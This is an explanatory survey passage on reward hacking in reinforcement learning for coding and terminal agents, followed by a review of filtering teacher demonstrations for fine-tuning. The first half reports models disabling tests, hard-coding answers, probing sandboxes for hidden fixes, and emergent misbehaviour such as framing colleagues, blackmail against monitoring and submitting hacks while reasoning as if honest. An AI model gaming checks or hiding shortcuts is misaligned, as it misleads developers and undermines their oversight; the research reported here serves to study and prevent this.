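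Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone. Two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the game, although the same loophole was open to them throughout. At least within a run of this length, a model therefore needs more than an exploitable verifier to learn a shortcut, because it also has to try the shortcut.

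Demonstrations can supply that first attempt. Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution, although nobody had asked it to. This filter can't remove those cases, because they pass the test. About 1.2% of the remaining demonstrations, or fewer than 200, contained cheating.

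They took the models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on this set, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. The models hardly ever cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then reached cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. As cheating spread, honest performance stalled or got worse. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

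Khalifa and colleagues also removed the cheating demonstrations and repeated both stages with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the model eventually solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. The test was as easy to cheat on as before, so the difference must come from the few cheating demonstrations.

They then tested whether the resistant models had simply been trained on too few examples. They built sets of 2,000 demonstrations in which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. Higher shares made cheating start earlier in all three small models they tested. At 5%, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a cheating rate of about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80% with every set, even though the 5% set has only 100 cheating demonstrations and the same model had mostly resisted nearly 200 in the larger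 set. The proportion seems to matter more than the number. But the smaller set also had far fewer honest solutions to learn the game from, and a model that plays badly has more to gain from cheating.

The demonstrations also affected how the models cheated. When the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it almost always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating on its own, always changed the target to a number it could reach.

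Cheating also spread to HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the models up to three tests per problem, hid the rest, and counted programs that hard-coded the expected answers to the visible tests instead of solving the problem. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share with hard-coded answers rose over the two stages of training from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was still 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. The pattern was similar on a set of harder LeetCode problems, but the rates were lower.

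The models cheated on HumanEval with a trick they had not practised, so they had learned something more general than how to disable a test. The size of the effect is less certain. A small language model, GPT-5-nano, classified which programs were cheating, and its agreement with human graders was moderate to substantial (0.60 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The cheating rate also excludes programs that fail the visible tests, so it rises when a model gets worse at solving problems honestly, even if the model cheats no more often.

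Once a model has a habit of cheating, reducing the reward for detected cheating helps. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted between 0.25 and 0.75 points, which brought the cheating rate below 20% while honest performance kept improving. On HumanEval, the largest penalty cut the rate from 38% to 15%. A cheating rollout still earns at least 0.25, so if all the others in its group fail, it gets the same advantage as it would with no penalty. But if several others solve the puzzle honestly, its reward is below the group's average and training discourages it. The penalty should therefore work best on tasks that the model can often solve honestly. Telling the model not to tamper with the tests stopped the cheating faster but damaged honest performance, which fell to zero under the stricter of the two wordings.

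Cheating probably spreads faster in the testbed than in a generated pool, because one trick works on every puzzle and the model can edit the test. Many training systems prevent such edits by keeping the verifier in a separate container. In a generated pool such as TMax, each faulty task may need a slightly different shortcut, and many tasks have none.

### When shortcuts take over

If a task pool has loopholes, the way it is used affects how soon an agent comes to rely on them. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on LeetCode programming problems, with more than 19 million rollouts. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters in two deliberately exploitable environments. In one, a model could earn the reward by passing a test it had written. In the other, it could see the example tests and write a program that worked only for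 those. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of rollouts involve hacking.

Some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach the halfway mark, so the initial hacking rate did not determine the onset. With the same starting model, the onset moved substantially when Deng and colleagues changed the learning rate, the task order or the number of rollouts per task. It also varied between repetitions of the same run.

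Larger groups of rollouts could make hacking start earlier in training. Deng and colleagues used between 16 and 64 rollouts per task. If a model hacks once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one hack, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. This is a drawback of larger groups, which made training more stable for Ivison and colleagues.

Starting with easy tasks, a common practice, led to an earlier onset of hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard tasks for later, and that few honest solutions compete with a hack on those tasks. The advantage formula supports this explanation. In a group of eight attempts with four honest successes and one hack, the hack and the honest solutions each get an advantage of about +0.77. If the hack is the only success, it gets +2.65.

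To compare task orders without training a model on each, they built a simulator, SimHack. For every task, it keeps the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step it draws a batch of outcomes and updates these probabilities. In simplified form, the rule is

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here $S_t$ holds the current probabilities for all tasks, $B_t$ is the batch of outcomes, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and the term $\beta$ adds new ones. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the whole batch, so a rewarded hack on one task can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fitted the rule to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict eight types of run with the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average.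 Estimates based on five real runs of each type were off by 23.5% when compared with five other runs of the same type, which shows how much luck affects the timing.

They then used the simulator to pick four task orders and tested them in real training. On average, hacking began after almost twice as many steps (96.6% more) as with four ordinary orders. Before hacking began, the models also slightly more often produced correct code without hacking, a relative increase of 4.7%. All these runs used the same tasks with the same loopholes, so a developer who compares two pools only by their number of defects could easily misjudge which is riskier to train on.

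In the environment with visible tests, ordinary wrong programs were common among those that passed only the examples. Programs with answers written into them were much rarer but came to dominate. The simulator can also rank tasks by how strongly a hack on one spreads to the rest, and its top-ranked tasks included some where the model had written in answers or used a crude shortcut. If such rankings are reliable, repairing a few tasks could delay hacking considerably. The false rewards in the study of weak Python tests were similarly concentrated in a few tasks.

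Even when hacking starts later, a developer still has to notice it and stop training. Deng and colleagues also count a working solution as a hack if the model wrote itself a test that accepts bad work, so a hacking rate of 50% does not mean that half of the problems went unsolved. Every problem in an environment had the same loophole, so the runs do not show how quickly hacking would spread through a pool in which only some tasks have one.

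### Searching for the known fix

Models that have finished training also act as if they expect a loophole. In a bug-fixing task, a badly prepared environment may still contain the developers' own fix. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested whether models look for the fix when it is not there. He took 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects (Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM) and removed all later changes from the version history. The sandbox had no internet access, and the agents could read files but not edit them. Each model attempted each task three times.

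Gui sorted the attempts to find the answer into three levels of severity. The mildest is looking for versions of the code newer than the starting point. The next is searching the version-control system's internal storage for deleted material. The most serious is searching the rest of the machine for another copy of the code or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox. Models typically began by trying to solve the task themselves and started searching for the answer when they got stuck.

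Gui gives no overall rate, but his results for the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks allow a rough estimate. This estimate excludes one task, repairing a failed build, because searching the installed software is part of that job. On the other nine, eight models from Chinese developers showed at least one of the listed behaviours in 35 of 72 combinations of model and task, or 49%. A combination counts if the behaviour appeared in any of the three runs, so the share of individual runs could be much lower. Kimi K2.7 Code showed none of the behaviours on the nine tasks, while two MiniMax models showed at least one on eight. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui reports separately, showed none on any of the 20 tasks apart from the build repair.

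All of these attempts failed, and some may have been innocent. Gui rates listing the system's folders of installed libraries at his most serious level, but a programmer might do that just to check which version of a library is present. In other cases, the model was almost certainly looking for the answer. One DeepSeek model reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole project and then reset it, so the fix might still be there. It then searched the project's history, tried the network and looked for a second copy of the code.

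Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answer. This is plausible, since Zarov and colleagues found such leaks in several public pools. But Gui did not train any models, and his evidence fits other explanations. A model could have read about these leaks, which developers have discussed publicly since 2025. Looking up how a project solved a problem is also normal engineering practice, which a model could have learned from ordinary text. Testing Gui's explanation would require training two copies of one model, one on a pool with leaks and the other on the same pool with the leaks removed.

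The models kept searching even though Gui's sandbox leaked nothing. If he is right, closing a loophole protects the reward but may not remove a habit learned before it was closed.

### From shortcuts to wider misbehaviour

Most worryingly, an agent rewarded for cheating on coding tasks may become less trustworthy in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. The best-known study of it in reinforcement learning is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic.

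In one experiment, models trained in coding environments that came from a company's own training and were open to reward hacking. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) explains that the models were told about the hacks, either in the prompt or through earlier training on invented articles and papers that described them. After learning to hack, the models also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding rewards. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

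MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training prompt that hacking is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to hack, but it does not develop the wider misbehaviour. This suggests that hacking causes the wider harm when the model sees it as breaking the rules, because training then reinforces rule-breaking, whereas a model that has permission to hack is following instructions.

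Anthropic's models and environments are not public, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open ones. They trained two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS models on programming-contest problems with three loopholes, then measured misbehaviour in several situations. In one, an AI trading assistant can gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. In another, an AI can use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it. The table shows the highest-scoring runs with hints in the prompt and all the runs that learned to hack after training on documents.

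| Model and source of hints | Overall score | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 4.0–4.3% | 18% | 1–2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 10.0–12.8% | 39–65% | 4–10% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 5.7–6.3% | 15–25% | 9–15% |

Hacking was easy to reproduce, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Among the models trained on documents, most of the high scores came from a single test, which involved framing a colleague. Olmo 7B had the highest overall scores, but a copy trained without loopholes also drifted towards misbehaviour, so hacking may explain only part of those scores. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack from documents alone. When Golechha and colleagues combined documents and prompt hints by mistake, GPT-OSS 120B did learn to hack, but its misbehaviour score fell.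 Jose and Stastny note that the team also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, though it couldn't have shown much benefit with so little misbehaviour to prevent.

Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that a correct program would fail, and the prompt hinted at ways around the tests. Training lasted only 24 steps, and by the end the models that had learned to hack did so in nearly every rollout. Their misbehaviour scores rose at about the same time. Scores did not rise in this way in runs where the model never learned to hack.

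Two measures prevented the effect. With inoculation prompting, the models still hacked but scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Closing the loopholes, the closest thing in this research to training on a cleaned pool, also kept the scores low. That comparison may not be fair, though. If the closed version still had the wrong tests, hardly any rollout could have earned a reward, and the model would have learned very little.

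A third measure failed. Jose and Stastny trained the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in tests. The model's answers to questions and its arguments in debates supported this view. But after it had learned to hack, it scored higher for misbehaviour than models that had not been trained on the documents (0.37 to 0.55 in individual runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). A model's stated view of shortcuts is evidently a poor guide to how training on them will change it.

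These experiments show that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour in some models. They are weaker evidence that an ordinary task pool with faulty verifiers will cause such misbehaviour. The researchers told the models about the hacks, every task was exploitable, and the models eventually hacked in most or nearly all rollouts. An agent trained on TMax gets no such hints, and many of its tasks reward only honest work. The TMax studies measured success on technical benchmarks, which would not reveal whether an agent had become deceptive.

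Reading the agent's reasoning may not reveal the shortcut either. Golechha and colleagues tried several strengths of a penalty that keeps a model close to its original version. With a stronger penalty, Olmo 32B more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack without mentioning it. The agent in the backup task wrote openly that it had switched to Python, but a developer can't count on agents to disclose their shortcuts.

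## Filtering demonstrations for imitation learning

Developers also use generated task pools to collect demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A strong teacher model attempts the tasks, and a smaller student model learns to reproduce the recorded attempts. In the largest experiment on terminal tasks, removing the failed attempts cut the student's score by more than half.

### What the student copies

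SFT minimises the loss

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \sum_t \log \pi(y_{i,t})$$

Here $\pi(y_{i,t})$ is the probability the student assigns to token $t$ of demonstration $i$, given everything before it. The weight $w_i$ is 1 if the developer keeps the demonstration and 0 if the developer removes it. Apart from its clipping rule, GRPO trains on the student's own attempts in much the same way, but it uses the advantage as the weight. SFT has no negative weights, so it can train the student to imitate an attempt or leave the attempt out, but it can't train the student against it.

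Suppose a teacher sets up a server with thirty sensible commands and one wrong setting, and the tests fail. SFT without a filter teaches the student all thirty-one steps, which probably helps more than it hurts. A filter that keeps only successes discards them all. GRPO would discourage all thirty-one if other attempts in the group succeeded.

The student in SFT also doesn't search for whatever the verifier rewards. If the teacher takes a shortcut in one attempt out of eight, the shortcut appears in one demonstration out of eight, and unlike in GRPO, training does not increase that share.

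Faulty verifiers are mostly harmless in SFT unless a developer uses them to select the demonstrations. If seven honest attempts at a task fail and one that takes a shortcut passes, a success filter keeps only the shortcut. A verifier that rejects every attempt has no effect in GRPO, but as a filter it discards good demonstrations.

### An experiment in which filtering hurt

In the NVIDIA study *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt generated terminal tasks and trained Qwen3-8B on the recordings. They compared three versions of the data by testing the trained models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Qwen3-8B scores 2.5% before this training.

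| Demonstrations kept | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 12.4 ± 2.3 |
| Only completed attempts | 104,603 | 6.7 ± 2.2 |
| Only attempts that passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1 ± 2.1 |

If the ± figures are standard errors, the first and last rows differ by about 2.4 standard errors, so the difference is probably real. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

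Pi and colleagues offer two explanations. The filters discarded more than half of the data, and the unsuccessful attempts may have shown the student realistic errors and how to recover from them.

Most of the attempts that the filters removed, about 160,000, were ones the teacher never completed. If all the passing attempts were also completed, about 80% of the completed attempts passed, and the success filter removed only another 21,000. The experiment therefore mainly tests the effect of removing unfinished attempts, and it provides little evidence about attempts that the teacher finished but got wrong. Unfinished attempts are probably longer and come from harder tasks, so removing them may have left a set of short, easy demonstrations.

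### Whether size explains the fall

The filtered sets were smaller, so the students that used them trained for less time. Pi and colleagues went through each set twice in batches of 128, or about 4,100 updates for the full set and 1,300 for the successes. They also found that scores rose with the amount of data.

But another of the paper's results makes size alone a poor explanation. The full set combines 139,841 demonstrations on tasks that a model invented from a list of terminal skills with 124,366 on tasks adapted from existing problems. The skill-based part alone scored 12.4, the same as the full set. Since removing 47% of the data did not lower the score, it would be strange if removing another 21% of the original set, to match the size of the success-only set, lowered it by seven points.

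The adapted part alone scored 6.2, about as low as the filtered sets, so the filters may have hurt performance by removing mostly skill-based demonstrations. Pi and colleagues give no breakdown of the filtered sets and did not train on a random 83,448 demonstrations, which would have settled the question.

A study with the same teacher, student model, harness and benchmark as NVIDIA's is also evidence against dataset size as the explanation. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) built Terminal-Lego, a pool of tasks based on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. Qwen3-8B scored 10.5% after training on 8,100 successful DeepSeek-V3.2 demonstrations, twice the score of NVIDIA's success-only set with a tenth of the data. More repetition may have helped, since Yang and colleagues trained their final 8B model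 for seven passes. Still, a small set of only successes can clearly teach this student a good deal.

They also drew three random samples of about 15,000 demonstrations from NVIDIA's skill-based data and trained Qwen3-32B on each. These models scored between 17.2% and 19.9%, compared with 24.3% for a model trained on a similar number of Terminal-Lego demonstrations. About 84% of the Terminal-Lego demonstrations had passed their tests, while the NVIDIA samples probably contained many failed and unfinished attempts, because NVIDIA chose not to filter them. That fits the idea that successful demonstrations are more useful for training when the number of demonstrations is fixed. But the tasks also differ, since every Terminal-Lego task has a reference solution that passes its tests and NVIDIA's tasks have none.

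### What failed attempts teach

Yang and colleagues tested failures directly by training students on 2,500 DeepSeek-V3.2 attempts that had all failed.

| Demonstrations | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| 2,500 failed attempts | 3.5 | 16.1 |
| 1,100 successes on hard tasks | 7.1 | 13.8 |
| 8,100 successes | 10.5 | 20.6 |

The 32B student learned a great deal from attempts that never reached a correct result, slightly more than from 8,100 successes by Claude Opus 4.6 (about 15.5%). The 8B student learned almost nothing from the failures, and it learned more from less than half as many successes. This fits poorly with NVIDIA's second explanation, because NVIDIA's student was the same 8B model. The failures might still help a small student when mixed with successes, but Yang and colleagues did not test this separately.

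They tested whether demonstrations are valuable because they show recovery from errors, and found little evidence of this. For about 1,100 hard tasks, they compared the teacher's longest successful attempt with its shortest. The long attempts contained more errors, but students trained on them did slightly worse. In another test, they removed every demonstration with an error message in its output, which left 1,700 of the 8,100. The 32B student's score fell by only 1.5 points.

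The paper's explanation is that student models benefit from seeing the teacher look before it acts, for example by reading a file before editing it. In DeepSeek-V3.2's demonstrations, 13.4% of actions followed a look at the same file or folder, compared with 2.5% for Opus 4.6. Opus is a much better agent, scoring 69.4% on the benchmark to DeepSeek's 39.3%, but the students trained on its successes on the same tasks were the weakest. When Opus was told to inspect files first, its share of such actions rose to 6.6%, and the 32B student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%.

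To check that the student learns these steps by copying them, they kept the looking-only turns visible in the demonstrations but excluded them from the loss. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, though part of that drop could come from training on 40% fewer turns. In a second comparison with equal numbers of excluded turns, excluding the relevant looks from the loss lowered the score by about three points, and excluding the others lowered it by about one.

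Raoof and colleagues also found that demonstrations from GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest agent among the five teachers they compared, produced the weakest student. Whether an attempt passed its tests is evidently a crude measure of what a student can learn from it.

### Filters that seem to help

In *Meta-Task* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes each new task inside a running container and tests it there. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B then made 14,040 attempts at the tasks, of which 5,004 passed, and a judge kept 3,221 of those. Qwen3-32B scored 28.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on all the passing attempts and 31.8% after training on only those the judge kept. The share of tasks it solved at least once in three tries rose from 39.3% to 42.7%. The 3.3-point gain in the main score is about three tasks out of 89, and Pan and colleagues give no spread for it. But the smaller set produced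 higher scores despite having 36% fewer demonstrations, in a study where more data of the same kind otherwise helped.

The judge removed successful attempts that were too short to teach much, or in which code comments or an overly complete file of expected output had made the task easy. Both versions of the training data excluded the 9,036 failed attempts. The result therefore supports removing low-quality successes, and it doesn't conflict with NVIDIA's.

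Pan and colleagues chose to judge attempts because a judge that sees only a task's files often misses faults or raises false alarms. This makes sense for SFT, because a demonstration is still good if the teacher did the work honestly on a task with a weak test, and a filter on tasks would discard it. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts, so the task has to be sound.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on a much smaller scale in *CLI-Gym*. Their tasks ask an agent to repair a software environment that another agent has deliberately broken. They removed 126 of 417 successful attempts because the agent had taken fewer than 20 steps or had cheated, for instance by reading leftover version history or installation logs. They trained Qwen3-32B separately on the filtered and unfiltered sets and tested it on the 80 tasks of Terminal-Bench 1.0. When the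 model had no earlier training on agent work, it did slightly better with the unfiltered set (33.8% versus 32.4%). When it had first trained on 48,000 software-engineering demonstrations, it did better with the filtered set (38.9% versus 36.4%).

Lin and colleagues conclude that quality matters more than quantity once a model has basic agent skills. That may be true, and a model without those skills would plausibly benefit from any working example. But the two differences are only one and two tasks out of 80, so the reversal could easily be due to chance.

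The closest counterpart to NVIDIA's success filter is in Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Terminal-Universe*. They rebuilt working environments from recordings of earlier agents, wrote new tasks for them, and had Qwen3.7-Max attempt the tasks. Some tasks involve one project, while the harder ones require the agent to study one codebase in order to change another. They trained Qwen3.5-27B either on all attempts or only on those that passed, and averaged its scores over six runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the model scores 46.2% without this training.

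| Tasks | All attempts | Only passing attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One project | 56.0 ± 3.3 (35,100) | 56.4 ± 2.6 (25,400) |
| Two projects | 53.2 ± 2.1 (7,100) | 55.4 ± 2.7 (3,500) |

The numbers of demonstrations are in brackets. On one-project tasks, the filter made no measurable difference, which is mildly in its favour because the filtered set was smaller. Training on a random half of the unfiltered set gave a score of 53.2, so training on 25,400 unfiltered demonstrations would probably have given about 54.7.

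On the two-project tasks, the gain was 2.2 points. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the six runs, that is about 1.6 standard errors, which is suggestive at best. Wu and colleagues take it as a sign that filtering matters more for harder tasks. The experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that the unfiltered set contained proportionally more failures because the teacher failed half of these tasks and only 28% of the others.

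### Why the results differ

Here are the main comparisons side by side, with the unfiltered value first in the last two columns.

| Study | Student | What the filter removed | Demonstrations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Unfinished and failed attempts | 264,207 → 83,448 | 12.4 → 5.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, one project | Qwen3.5-27B | Failed attempts | 35,100 → 25,400 | 56.0 → 56.4 |
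| Wu and colleagues, two projects | Qwen3.5-27B | Failed attempts | 7,100 → 3,500 | 53.2 → 55.4 |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Easy or very short successes | 5,004 → 3,221 | 28.5 → 31.8 |
| Lin and colleagues, no earlier training | Qwen3-32B | Cheating or short successes | 417 → 291 | 33.8 → 32.4 |
| Lin and colleagues, earlier training | Qwen3-32B | Cheating or short successes | 417 → 291 | 36.4 → 38.9 |

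Much of the apparent conflict comes from using the same name for different operations. Only the first three rows of the table concern failures, and NVIDIA's filter mostly removed attempts that had been cut off.

The amount of data left after filtering doesn't explain the pattern, though it may matter. The filter on two-project tasks left only 3,500 demonstrations and did no harm, while NVIDIA's filter left 83,448 and apparently did a lot of harm.

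The one direct test of student size suggests that it does not explain the difference in results. Yang and colleagues found that the larger student learned more from failures, so a success filter should have harmed NVIDIA's small student less than it harmed the 27B model.

Teacher strength is a better candidate explanation, though nobody has varied it together with the filter. A weak teacher succeeds mostly on easy tasks, so keeping only its successes also makes the training set easier. Qwen3.7-Max passed 72% of the one-project tasks, so its successes probably still covered most of the range of difficulty, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 passed only about 32% of NVIDIA's tasks. A developer could test this explanation by training on equal numbers of successes and failures at the same tasks.

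The choice of teacher can also matter far more than the filter. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 35,800 of the old recordings, and its average score over two harnesses fell from 47.0 to 36.7. They then had Qwen3.7-Max solve the recovered tasks again, and training on the same number of these new demonstrations, with no success filter, raised the average to 52.1. Nearly all the old terminal recordings came from a public collection of 139,841 demonstrations. NVIDIA's skill-based set has the same number, so the two are probably the same data. If so, demonstrations that raised an 8B model's score from 2.5% to 12.4% made a newer and stronger model worse, much as Ivison and colleagues found with existing demonstrations.

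Filtering whole attempts may be too coarse. In *WebSTAR* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, fewer than half the steps in successful attempts were correct. Training only on the correct steps used about half the data and gave better results on every task than training on the whole successful attempts. Wu and colleagues similarly filter within sessions in which a simulated user makes several requests in turn. They remove the failed rounds at the end of a session but keep a failure that the teacher later repaired.

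Raoof and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal dataset sizes by training Qwen3-8B on 10,000 demonstrations in every comparison. Choosing the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote the longest responses gave an average score of 17.4 over three benchmarks, compared with 14.1 for random tasks. They attributed the gain to harder tasks, but choosing the tasks with the shortest responses also beat random selection, at 16.0. Filtering out attempts with fewer than five turns gave 19.9, and filtering out those that ran out of time gave 18.4. Longer attempts still gave better results when the researchers also matched the amount of text.

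The case for removal is strongest for short successes and for demonstrations in which the teacher cheated. Cheating may barely affect the student's score after SFT, but a developer who plans to follow SFT with reinforcement learning should still remove it, because in the number-game experiments a share of about 1% was enough for cheating to take over later.
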